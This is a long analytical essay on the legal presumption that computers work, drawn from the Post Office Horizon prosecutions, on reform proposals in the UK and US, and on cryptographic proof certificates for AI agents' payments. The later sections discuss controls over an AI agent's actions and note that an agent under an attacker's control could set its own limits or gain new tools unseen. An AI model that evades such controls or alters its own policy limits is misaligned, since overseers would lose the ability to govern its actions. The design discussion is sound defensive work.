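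The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, who told the jury that the Callendar Square bug had not affected Misra's branch at West Byfleet. In 2019 the Post Office was still arguing that this bug had ended in 2006, but Fraser found that its effects had continued until 2010, a period that includes all of Misra's time at the branch. Her lawyers therefore had good reason to ask for more data, though the finding leaves open whether the bug caused her losses.

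Jenkins had also written a report, dated 29 September 2010, on the bug that made discrepancies vanish from the screen. The jury did not hear about it. The bug was in a later version of Horizon and could not have caused Misra's shortfall, but the report would have helped her lawyers test the claim that Horizon was robust and that Fujitsu would have noticed anything serious.

Nobody had seen Misra take any money, and investigators had found no sign that she had spent or hidden it. The prosecuting barrister told the jury that if there had been a problem with the computer, Misra would have been aware of it. The same belief, that computer errors would be obvious to the user, had persuaded the Law Commission. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

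After Misra's case, a senior Post Office lawyer wrote that his team had been able to "destroy" an unprecedented attack on Horizon. He hoped the case would deter other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". A colleague working on another prosecution the next month did not mention Misra's case to the defence solicitors, writing that they "can find that out for themselves".

### How the convictions fell

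The evidence came out because more than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together and obtained documents that no criminal defendant had seen. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Fraser compared the Post Office's denials of Horizon's faults to insisting that the earth is flat. He held that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had many faults, and he found the Post Office's confidence in it unjustified until at least 2017.

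The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then sent 42 convictions to the Court of Appeal. The judges had to decide whether each defendant could have had a fair trial, and whether it had been so wrong to prosecute that the case was an affront to justice. The Post Office accepted that 39 of the trials had been unfair, but accepted that the prosecution was an affront to justice in only four of those cases. The court ruled against the Post Office on both questions in all 39 cases and quashed the convictions. It dismissed the other three appeals because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution.

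The judges found that in the 39 cases, the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and had neither investigated them properly nor told the defendants. They also saw advice from 2013 in which a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and had left them out of his witness statements. After Clarke told the company to keep a central record of Horizon's faults, he learned that someone had ordered the minutes of the meetings about them to be shredded.

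More appeals succeeded, but slowly. *ODonnell v POL* (2023) lists six earlier Court of Appeal judgments on Horizon convictions, and by early 2024 the courts had quashed only about 100. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest at once through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. It covered convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences in branches that were using Horizon. The Scottish Parliament passed its own Act.

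The Act cleared people without requiring them to show that Horizon's figures had been essential to the case against them, and ministers accepted that it would probably clear some who were guilty. It excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected. Parliament did not examine individual cases, so the Act adds no evidence about what caused the convictions.

The government had paid about £1 billion in redress to more than 7,300 people by June 2025. Someone with a quashed conviction can take a fixed sum of £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. MPs have continued to press ministers on the subject, and in June 2026 the government issued a further reply, this time to the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026).

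The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. That volume dealt mainly with the harm to sub-postmasters and with redress. Williams found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors. He left his detailed findings on the prosecutions to a later volume.

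### Was the presumption to blame?

Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, blames the presumption for the convictions. He said in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that the Post Office had put computer evidence before the courts with a presumption that nobody could question it. This overstates the law, because a defendant needs only some evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption. The government has put more stress on the Post Office's deliberate failures to investigate and disclose.

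*Hamilton* supports the government's view. In their general conclusions, the judges blamed those failures and did not mention the presumption. They said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", but they were describing the prosecutor's conduct, which no rule of evidence allowed. Tracy Felstead was a teenager when Post Office investigators asked her, "can you demonstrate how you did not steal the money?" The presumption did not require her to answer that, because it concerned whether the computer was working, and the prosecution still had to prove theft.

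Many defendants pleaded guilty, so their cases never reached a trial where the presumption could apply. Josephine Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, was charged with theft although the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of it. The Post Office agreed to drop the charge if she admitted false accounting and repaid about £36,000, and it refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer. The presumption may have influenced lawyers' advice to people in her position, but the threat of prison for theft probably mattered more.

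If there had been no presumption but the Post Office had still hidden the faults, juries would probably still have convicted. The Post Office would have had to bring evidence that Horizon worked, and it had some ready. Jenkins, an engineer, ended most of his statements by saying that he fully believed Horizon would "accurately record all data that is submitted to it". Jurors would have heard this and nothing about the Known Error Log. At Misra's trial, both sides called experts on whether Horizon worked, so the prosecution did not need the presumption, and the jury still convicted her.

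If the presumption had stayed but the Post Office had handed over its records, defendants would easily have had enough evidence of faults to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Horizon's figures were right. The Court of Appeal thought that all 39 prosecutions would then have gone differently. On this comparison, the failure to disclose was a more important cause of the convictions than the presumption.

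Prosecutors also obtained convictions based on Capture, an earlier Post Office program that some branches used in the 1990s. Section 69 was still in force then, so prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its output. In 2024 Kroll, an investigations firm hired by the government, concluded that there was a reasonable likelihood that Capture had created false shortfalls. If those convictions turn out to be unsafe, a rule requiring proof that the computer worked will have failed to prevent them.

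The courts have been slow to settle that question. The first Capture case to go to the Court of Appeal is that of the late Pat Owen, a sub-postmistress from Kent whom a jury convicted of theft in 1998. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the appeal, although the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims. In June, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

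The presumption still did harm, because it reduced what the Post Office had to do before going to court. In several of the 39 cases, nothing suggests that the Post Office ever obtained the audit data. It could prosecute on Horizon's totals and wait to see whether the defendant objected. In 2010 one of its lawyers, preparing the case against Allison Henderson, a sub-postmistress in Norfolk, wrote that Henderson would probably challenge Horizon and that the prosecution would then be "under pressure to disclose a huge amount of Horizon data". If prosecutors had needed to prove in every case that the system was reliable, they would have faced that pressure from the start, whether or not the defendant knew enough to object.

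The presumption also meant that a sub-postmaster needed some evidence that Horizon might have been faulty. The best evidence was in the PEAKs, the Known Error Log and the audit data, which the Post Office could obtain but she could not. She might not even know that these records existed. According to the appellants' barrister in *Hamilton*, the Post Office would not consider that Horizon might be wrong unless a sub-postmaster could give the date and time of the error. She could hardly do that without the data. The presumption was rebuttable in law, but the Post Office made it nearly conclusive in practice by withholding the evidence she needed.

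The Law Commission's 1997 assurance was meant to protect defendants in this position. But a judge can act on it only if he knows that the defence is missing something, and the Post Office kept this from the judges as well as the defence.

Each conviction then made the next one easier. In January 2012 a member of the Post Office's board asked for an assurance that the press reports about Horizon were unfounded. Part of the answer was that the company had won every criminal prosecution in which it had relied on the system's integrity. It had won those cases without showing the courts its records of Horizon's faults, and was now using the wins as evidence that Horizon worked.

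## What should replace the presumption?

Abolishing the presumption would not by itself have saved the sub-postmasters, because they still would not have seen the records of Horizon's faults. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, reports that apparently nobody quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. A replacement has to settle who must produce evidence about a computer, what kind, and at what stage of a case. The courts must also be able to afford it. British reformers have proposed several designs since 2020, and Parliament has adopted none of them.

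### Two clauses in the House of Lords

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, proposed that Parliament bring back section 69 and repeal the 1999 provision that had abolished it. Under her Amendment 61, anyone offering a computer record in a criminal trial would again have had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had made no difference. The amendment's text appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, a reprint of the official record.

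The note printed with the amendment mentioned only prosecutors, but the old section applied to the defence too. In the invented dispute, if the clerk wanted to use the firm's access log to show that someone had used her password while she was on a train, she would first have needed a witness or a certificate to vouch for her accuser's computer. Restoring the old wording might also have revived the old case law, including the ruling that a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills. Chakrabarti pointed out that section 69 had allowed for rules of court on scrutinising computer evidence. Stricter rules might have solved this problem, but her amendment did not require any.

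She withdrew it after the minister objected, and on 10 March she proposed a different clause, Amendment 21, which Parallel Parliament also reprints. Under this clause a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable. Rules of court would have to give the parties a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence and set out what to consider when judging its reliability and weight.

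| | Amendment 61 (February) | Amendment 21 (March) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Statements in documents produced by a computer | Anything produced by or obtained from a computerised device or system |
| When a party must show reliability | Whenever it offers such a document | When the other side makes a challenge that the court considers reasonable |
| What the party must show | The computer was working properly, or any fault made no difference | The evidence is reliable |
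| Standard | Beyond reasonable doubt for a prosecutor | The court is "reasonably satisfied" |
| Common-law presumption | Not mentioned, though a prosecutor could not use it to satisfy section 69 | Abolished |

The March clause sets a better test, because a large system always has faults and what matters is whether they affected the record in the case. It also means that nobody has to prove what is not disputed. Its weakness is the word "reasonably". A sub-postmaster who knew that her figures were wrong, but not why, might have had no basis for a reasonable challenge. Horizon's totals could then have gone before the jury on the second ground, much as they did under the presumption.

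The clause left this problem to rules of court, and did not say that those rules must require anyone to hand over fault records. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who supported the amendment, asked in the March debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system", according to Parallel Parliament.

Kidron had already tried to replace the presumption through a different bill. Her clause, which she explained in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, was closely based on the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023. That Act gives electronic versions of shipping and other trade documents the same legal effect as paper if they are kept on a reliable system. It lists things a court may consider when judging reliability, such as the system's security and any independent audits. Kidron asked why a computer's reliability could be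 examined for trade but not in a trial.

Stephen Mason, a barrister who helped to develop an earlier amendment, would keep the presumption only for instruments that courts already recognise as trustworthy. Speed cameras would still be presumed correct, but the owner of an accounting system would have to prove that the system worked correctly. Someone would have to decide which classes of instrument qualify, and an instrument's software can change a great deal under the same name.

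### Disclosure before anyone objects

Marshall, Mason and seven co-authors, including Christie, Ladkin and Littlewood, wrote a proposal that begins with disclosure. They submitted it to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020, at the ministry's request, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), a notice from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (IALS) in London.

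Their scheme has two stages. The party relying on a computer first hands over records that a well-run organisation should have anyway, such as logs of known errors, audits, and records of changes to the software. If these reveal a problem, or if the party can't produce them, it must then prove that the evidence in the case is sound.

This design addresses what went wrong in the Horizon cases. Seema Misra's lawyers would have received the Known Error Log before her trial without having to know it existed. They would not have had to persuade a judge that a request was justified, or argue about how many requests the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu allowed.

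Requiring prosecutors to produce specific, named documents would not guarantee honesty. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and broke it. But that duty lets the prosecutor decide what might help. Naming the documents leaves less to the prosecutor's judgement, and a judge can see at once whether one is missing.

The larger weakness is that a log of known errors omits faults that nobody has recognised yet. The fault that multiplied £8,000 at Dalmellington had existed for five years before Fujitsu or the Post Office recognised it as a bug. If a clean log ended the inquiry, the scheme would bring back the presumption for the faults that are hardest to find. A defendant who has seen the records must still be able to argue that something is missing from them.

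Other designs rely on a person's assurance instead of the underlying records. Kelman and Sizer, for example, wanted fuller statements from managers. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, suggested a system of assurances in its response to the government's call for evidence. Such assurances would be cheaper than disclosure and would give the court a named person to question, but their value depends on what that person knows and is willing to say. Gareth Jenkins, who knew more about Horizon than almost anyone, repeatedly gave the courts assurances about it.

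A still milder reform would still admit the evidence but have the judge warn the jury about it. English judges already give such a warning under *R v Turnbull* (1976) when a case depends on a disputed eyewitness identification. They explain why an honest and convincing witness can be mistaken, and they stop the case if the identification is poor and nothing else supports it. At Misra's trial, a similar warning would have contradicted the prosecuting barrister's claim that Misra would have noticed any problem with the computer. It would not have helped the many defendants who pleaded guilty, because no jury heard their cases.

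### Would the courts grind to a halt?

Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who replied for the government, accepted on 11 February that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she objected that Amendment 61 covered too much, according to Parallel Parliament's record of her speeches. Computer evidence includes a bank's accounting software, but also the text messages, emails, social media posts, medical records, vehicle licensing printouts and lists of previous convictions that criminal courts see every day. She said the courts could come to "a standstill" if someone had to prove that the computer behind each of these was sound.

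The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges, lawyers and others who write the rules for criminal courts, had the same worry. The minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly.

This is a good objection to Amendment 61. Most of those text messages are genuine and undisputed, so the effort would rarely change a verdict. Some of it would also be impossible. A prosecutor can ask a British shop for its tills' error log, but may have no way to get one from an American messaging company. A strict rule could then exclude a threat that the victim has on her phone and the sender does not deny. Delay also harms defendants, particularly those in prison awaiting trial.

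The objection is much weaker against a rule that requires proof only when someone disputes the evidence, or one that requires disclosure without a hearing. Suppose a retailer's till system features in 200 prosecutions over five years. If the law required proof in every case, the retailer would need 200 certificates or witnesses. If it required proof only after a serious challenge, and one defendant in 20 made one, there would be ten hearings. If it required disclosure at the start, the retailer would need one file, which it would update when the software changed and copy for each new case. The Post Office brought about 700 prosecutions, and nearly all the records about Horizon's faults would have been relevant to many of them.

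These figures are invented, and neither the minister nor the committee published an estimate of the real costs. The number of challenges would also depend on the rule. If a bare objection could force the prosecution to prove its case, defence lawyers might object routinely, as the Law Commission feared in 1995. Amendment 21 guards against this by letting the court dismiss unreasonable challenges, but the court could also dismiss a challenge from a defendant who has a good case and no documents.

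Courts can solve much of this problem by requiring disclosure before they ask a defendant to identify a possible fault. She may be unable to identify one until she has seen the records. Once she has seen them and had help understanding them, the court can fairly expect something more specific than the remark that computers make mistakes. Requiring disclosure and then a reasonable challenge would therefore work better than requiring either alone.

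Supporters of reform also point to other countries. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords about a letter in which Levitt had compared foreign rules. Levitt wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure. Arbuthnot said that criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt".

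That is some evidence that stricter rules are workable, but a summary in a letter does not show how often courts in those countries enforce them or what enforcement costs. A signed certificate of the Indian kind may be cheap because it tests very little. The Law Commission made a similar argument against special rules in 1995, when it was reassured by countries that had no such rules and no problems it knew of. Neither comparison accounts for undiscovered wrongful convictions.

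### Generated evidence and stored messages

Another reply to the objection about cost is to apply stricter rules only to evidence that software generates, not to messages and pictures that it merely stores. The UK government's call for evidence started from a similar distinction, since it was about evidence "generated by software".

In its response, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed that the law define software-generated evidence as information that is offered as evidence of a fact and was produced by software or an algorithm "rather than by direct human perception or input". It would then sort technologies into three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Courts would scrutinize the first tier, which includes face recognition, most closely, and the prosecution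 would have the burden of proof.

The distinction works well at the extremes. A person writes the words of a threatening text message, and software only has to deliver them unchanged, whereas a face-recognition score has no human author. But software generates parts of even the text message, including the time and the sender's number, and a case may depend on them. If the defendant says he was asleep at ten past three, when the message was recorded as sent, the dispute is about the time.

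Accounting records are harder to classify. A Horizon total combined what staff typed with what the program did to it. The three extra receipts at Dalmellington looked like deliberate entries by the sub-postmaster. A court would have to know about the bug to tell whether those receipts were human input, so it can't use that classification to decide whether to look for a bug. Similarly, a rule that exempted stored records might have exempted the corrupted hospital data in the Welsh nurses' case.

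Sorting systems by complexity carries a different risk. Horizon did addition and subtraction, not complex probabilistic reasoning, yet it produced false shortfalls for years. In the invented dispute, the firm's AI agent might go into the top tier, but the program that checks its proof follows fixed rules, so the firm could argue for much more lenient treatment of the certificate that program produces. The law would then be strict about the agent but lenient about the certificate, which is what the firm wants to use against the clerk.

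Levitt suggested a different boundary in February, saying she could see "a very different case" for reform when a conviction rests only or mainly on computer evidence. This would have covered the Horizon cases, where nothing else showed that money was missing. But it would also cover a prosecution for sending threats in which the messages are nearly all the evidence and nobody disputes them. Judges also often have to decide what to admit before knowing what the other evidence will show.

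It is probably more useful to ask what the parties disagree about. If a man admits a message came from his phone but says his brother sent it, the reliability of the software hardly matters. But the case may depend entirely on the software's reliability if a shopkeeper says she never took the money the computer reports. Asking this question doesn't require a definition of generated evidence, and it limits the cost because parties don't dispute the reliability of most computer records. It only works if the defendant knows enough to dispute the software's reliability, which is another reason to begin with disclosure.

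### The government's choice of court rules

The call for evidence ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025. Ten months later, Levitt told the Lords that the government was still evaluating the responses. Lord Beamish accused ministers of "hiding behind consultation", which she denied. Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokespeople both backed reform in the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament, so the delay had little to do with party politics.

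By then Levitt had met Chakrabarti's supporters, and Arbuthnot came away believing that Levitt meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of a new statute. When Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 on 10 March, she said that the "devil will be in the detail" of the rules and of guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service. Her supporters accepted the plan as progress, but Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked for a more careful look at the presumption later. Arbuthnot said that the plan left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when it often is not. He also asked for changes to the rules for civil cases, such as the one that bankrupted Lee Castleton.

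The plan reached the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee on 1 May. The committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debates. According to its agenda, the rules are meant "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Those conditions are in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which concern business documents and the information that people put into machines.

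This reform is much smaller than either of Chakrabarti's clauses. Its two sections do not require anyone to prove that a computer processed its information correctly, so the presumption would survive. The committee probably could not have abolished the presumption anyway, because it is part of the common law. At its next meeting, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that too is a matter for the common law.

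Better compliance with section 129 might still help. To prove what a sub-postmaster had typed into Horizon, a prosecutor would have needed better evidence than the total. The obvious source was the audit data, which the Post Office seems not to have obtained in several cases. If the new rules made prosecutors state what information a figure depends on and how they will prove it, some would discover that their case was weak before charging anyone. But a prosecutor could also say that the defendant had entered the figures herself and signed the accounts, and offer no further proof.

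The committee's next set of amendments did not include the draft rules. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which ministers laid before Parliament in July and mostly took effect on 5 October, left the part on hearsay unchanged. The committee scheduled further meetings for 24 July and 2 October. The Starmer government, which issued the call for evidence, has since left office, and it is unclear whether its successor will finish the work or go further.

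### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American reformers started from a different problem. Federal courts do not presume that computers work, but a party can sometimes get a machine's output into evidence more easily than a person's opinion. Under Rule 702, an expert's testimony in federal court must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If the expert used AI, the court can examine that too. But a police officer might run a face-recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works, and Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the officer or the program.

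Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version that the federal courts published for comment in August 2025 would apply the same four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if that evidence would count as expert testimony had it come from a person. The committee of judges and lawyers responsible for the evidence rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

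Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, noted that an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated. The limit to expert-like evidence would have left out most printouts, but lawyers could have argued at length about where that limit lies. A witness at a January 2026 hearing objected to borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for algorithms and wanted standards written for machines (testimony in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules).

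Commenters also disagreed about timing. A few said there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules then rewrote the rule and included the new text in its May report to its supervising body. The revised version applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of everything a machine generates. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

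The explanatory note suggests asking whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether its records allow someone to audit or reproduce the output, and whether the opponent has had enough information about how the system works. It also recommends considering a jury instruction that would be close to the reverse of the English presumption, telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

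Even so, the rule would not have helped the sub-postmasters much. Horizon added up transactions, and a bookkeeper who reports a total is not usually giving an expert opinion. The new definition of AI, which answered the complaint about breadth, covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Rule 707 is therefore even less likely to apply to ordinary accounting programs, the kind of software that has caused the best-known miscarriages of justice.

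The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to put the new draft out for comment yet. It planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether the rule is needed at all. The supervising body took no action on the draft in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's article *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The next proposals, published in August in the US Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), included changes to two other evidence rules but not to Rule 707. The revised text would need another round of public comment before it could take effect.

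The same committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI) but is keeping it in reserve. A party who calls a recording fake would first need enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. This resembles the English evidential burden, and it may be fair for deepfakes, because someone accused because of a fake recording knows that she never said the words and may be able to show where she was at the time. The burden may be harder to meet for someone accused because of a software fault, who may know only that the figure is wrong.

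If the invented dispute reached an American federal court and the firm offered its agent's own conclusion that the payment had been proper, Rule 707 could well apply, because an auditor might otherwise give that conclusion as an expert opinion. But the firm could argue that the proof certificate is not a product of AI, because ordinary software makes and checks it. Some commenters on the draft expected AI to become "self-validating" one day, so that no expert would need to vouch for it, and a firm with a valid certificate might claim that its AI already was. However, the validation tests in the committee's note measure how often a system's answers turn out to be right, while the certificate proves that one payment met a specification.

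## What does a cryptographic proof about an AI agent's action prove?

In the invented dispute, the agent's proof certificate shows that the £9,600 payment to supplier 42 met the firm's specification. To weigh this evidence, a court would need to know exactly what statement the proof covers and how likely a false statement would be to pass.

### Signatures, logs, attestations and proofs

The firm would probably hold other technical evidence about its agent. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a particular request was within the policy, and evidence of what the system then did.

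| Evidence | What it establishes | What it depends on | What it leaves open about the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of the agent's key signed this payment order, and nobody has altered it since | The key has stayed secret | Whether the order was within the rules |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since an outsider took a copy of the fingerprints | The software recorded events correctly in the first place | Whether an event is missing, such as an edit to the bank details |
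| Hardware attestation | A particular program was running on a secure chip | The chip and its maker's keys | What data the program received, and whether the program was any good |
| Proof certificate | The payment and the data used in the proof satisfied the specification | The mathematics and the proof software | Whether the data was true and the specification adequate |

Hardware attestation covers a whole program and not just one specification, but Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives two reasons why it can't replace the other kinds of evidence. First, agents can acquire new tools while they run without changing the attested program. If the firm's agent gained a tool for editing supplier records, its attestation would stay the same. Zhou therefore proposes putting a fingerprint of the agent's complete list of tools into its credentials, so that any change to the list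 makes them invalid. Second, attestation doesn't record what the agent did, so an investigator would still need a log.

Gopalakrishna combines attestation with a proof. The attestation contains a fingerprint of the value that the proof is about, and the proof includes a fingerprint of the attestation, so nobody can swap either for one from another transaction. Together they are meant to show that an identified program supplied the value. But the program has to get the value from an outside source. Amazon's secure enclaves, for example, have no network connection of their own, so they receive data through a host computer that the scheme does not trust. Gopalakrishna specifies an encrypted channel from the source records into the enclave but has not measured one. He also tested the attestation only with a hardware stand-in whose secret key anyone can work out, so his tests show that the parts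 work together but not that the combination is secure.

### Turning the policy into an equation

In Gabbay's scheme, a person first writes the policy as a predicate, a statement that is true or false of any given payment. Suppose the firm has only two approved suppliers, numbers 17 and 42. The predicate is then "the supplier is 17 or 42, and the amount equals the order, and the amount is at most 10,000". The remaining steps are mechanical, but this one takes judgement because the person has to turn "approved supplier" into a pair of numbers.

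A compiler, a program that translates one formal language into another, turns the predicate into arithmetic. In Gabbay's version, 0 means valid and any positive number means invalid. To test whether two numbers are equal, the compiler subtracts one from the other and squares the result, which gives 0 only if they match. "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication because a product is 0 if any factor is 0. A comparison such as "at most 10,000" gives 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

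The compiler squares each difference so that no test gives a negative result. If it only subtracted, a payment £100 above its order and another £100 below would add up to 0, and the pair would pass. When no result is negative, the sum is 0 only if every result is 0.

With *s* for the supplier's number, the firm's policy becomes:

(*s* − 17)² × (*s* − 42)² + (amount − order)² + limit check = 0

| Payment | List check | Order check | Limit check | Total |
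|---|---|---|---|---|
| £9,600 to supplier 42, with an order for £9,600 | 25² × 0² = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, valid |
| £9,600 to supplier 43, with an order for £9,600 | 26² × 1² = 676 | 0 | 0 | 676, invalid |
| £9,600 to supplier 42, with an order for £9,500 | 0 | 100² = 10,000 | 0 | 10,000, invalid |
| £10,400 to supplier 17, with an order for £10,400 | 0² × 25² = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, invalid |

The size of a positive total has no meaning, so the payment that scores 10,000 is not worse than the one that scores 1. The equation does not include the owner of the bank account, so the first payment scores 0 whether the money goes to a real supplier or a fraudster.

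Real systems need more elaborate arithmetic. A firm with 400 suppliers would not want to multiply 400 squares together, and Gabbay expects practical compilers to use lookup methods, which prove that a number occurs in a table. The limit check also has to become an equation, and Gopalakrishna's system does this by proving that the amount and the unused part of the limit are both whole numbers that fit into a fixed number of binary digits. The unused part is 10,000 − 9,600 = 400, which is 256 + 128 + 16. A number *b* is a binary digit if *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, because only 0 and 1 satisfy that equation. A payment of £10,400 would leave −400, and no set of binary digits adds up to a negative number.

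Proof systems also usually do arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach a large prime. This can break the rule about sums. If the prime is 13, for example, 2² + 3² = 13, which counts as 0 although neither square is 0. A compiler for such a system has to use encodings that prevent this. Gabbay chose his version for clarity, and in June 2026 he was still working on one that a proof system could run efficiently.

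Some policies depend on a chain of earlier results, such as a monthly total for each supplier. Gabbay shows how to handle these using powers as an example. To prove that 2² = 4, a prover must also supply the earlier steps, 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with a pointer from each step to the one before. If the prover leaves out the earlier steps, the check fails even though 2² is 4. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the payment may have been within the policy but the evidence for it incomplete.

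### The statement inside the certificate

Gabbay's certificate has six parts:

(policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π)

The policyID identifies the predicate and the version of the compiler that translated it. The action is the proposed payment, and pub is the public data needed to check it. The next two parts identify the approved key for checking proofs and the settings of the proof system. The last, π, is the proof itself. The statement it is meant to prove is:

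∃*w*. *R*(pub, *w*) = 0

Here *R* is the equation the compiler produced for this policy and action, and *w* is the private input. In words, at least one private input makes *R* equal 0, given the public data.

"There exists" is a weaker claim than it may sound in court. If the purchase order is part of the private input and nothing in the public data refers to it, the order check proves only that some number equals 9,600, which is true of any £9,600 payment. The agent could invent an order for that amount and still produce a valid proof.

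The public data therefore has to include a commitment to the real purchase order. A commitment is a value that locks in a piece of data without revealing it. The equation must also require the private input to match the commitment. If the firm published a commitment to its orders and supplier list every morning, the certificate would tie each payment to that morning's records. An auditor who later obtained the records could check that they were the ones the agent had used.

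Gopalakrishna uses a common type of commitment, *C* = *vG* + *rH*, where *v* is the hidden amount, *r* is a random number that disguises it, and *G* and *H* are fixed public points on a curve. Anyone can subtract the commitment from 10,000 × *G* to get a commitment to 10,000 − *v* without learning *v*. This lets his system check that a hidden amount is within a public limit, such as 10,000.

### Checking the proof before the money moves

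The firm's payment system would check the certificate with the approved key and refuse to pay if the check failed. This check could stop a payment that breaks the specification, whereas a log can only help people find out afterwards what went wrong. How well this works depends on several arrangements around the proof.

Someone other than the agent has to choose the rules. Gopalakrishna keeps them in a registry that only a governance team can sign, because an agent under an attacker's control could otherwise register a very high limit and comply with it. The payment system must also refuse the same certificate if it is presented twice. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández give each request a single-use number and a validity period, and they point out that the checking system must track the used numbers itself. If its records are wrong, the proof won't prevent a second payment.

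Also, a proof can control payments only if no one can pay without one, so Gopalakrishna's system rejects any governed action that arrives without a certificate. He tried five orders on a live connection. The system accepted the one that complied and rejected one with no proof, one with an altered proof, one with a proof copied from another order, and one for an amount over the limit.

Even then, the proof covers only the request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a valid proof does not show that the system carried out the request it had approved, or that the circumstances were still the same when it did. The firm's system might check a payment at 4:10 and send it at 4:15. If someone changed supplier 42's bank details in between, the certificate would still be valid, because 42 would still be on the list. To show where the money went, the firm would need the bank's records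 or other evidence of what its system did.

Rhodes and Kang try to provide such evidence in *Proof of Execution* (2026), using signed records instead of zero-knowledge proofs. They add the risk that the cryptography fails to the risks of the surrounding system, including the risk that the record of events is incomplete. This is sensible, because if the cryptography fails once in 10³¹ attempts but the software fails to record one event in 1,000, the court should worry about the missing events. Rhodes and Kang show that the record will be complete if the component that carries out actions is the only one with the credentials to do so.

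### How unlikely is a false proof?

The payment system can't see the private input, so it can't repeat the calculation. In many modern systems, the prover encodes its working as a polynomial, a sum of powers such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1, and locks it in with a commitment. The checking program then tests the polynomial at a random point. Two different polynomials with no power higher than *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so false working will almost certainly give the wrong value. If *d* is a million and there are 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false polynomial has about 5 chances in 10³² of passing.

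The software derives the point from a hash of everything the prover has locked in so far. Nobody has to be present to pick it, so an expert working for the clerk could check the same proof years later. But a forger can try repeatedly in private, so the system is secure only if each attempt has a tiny chance of success.

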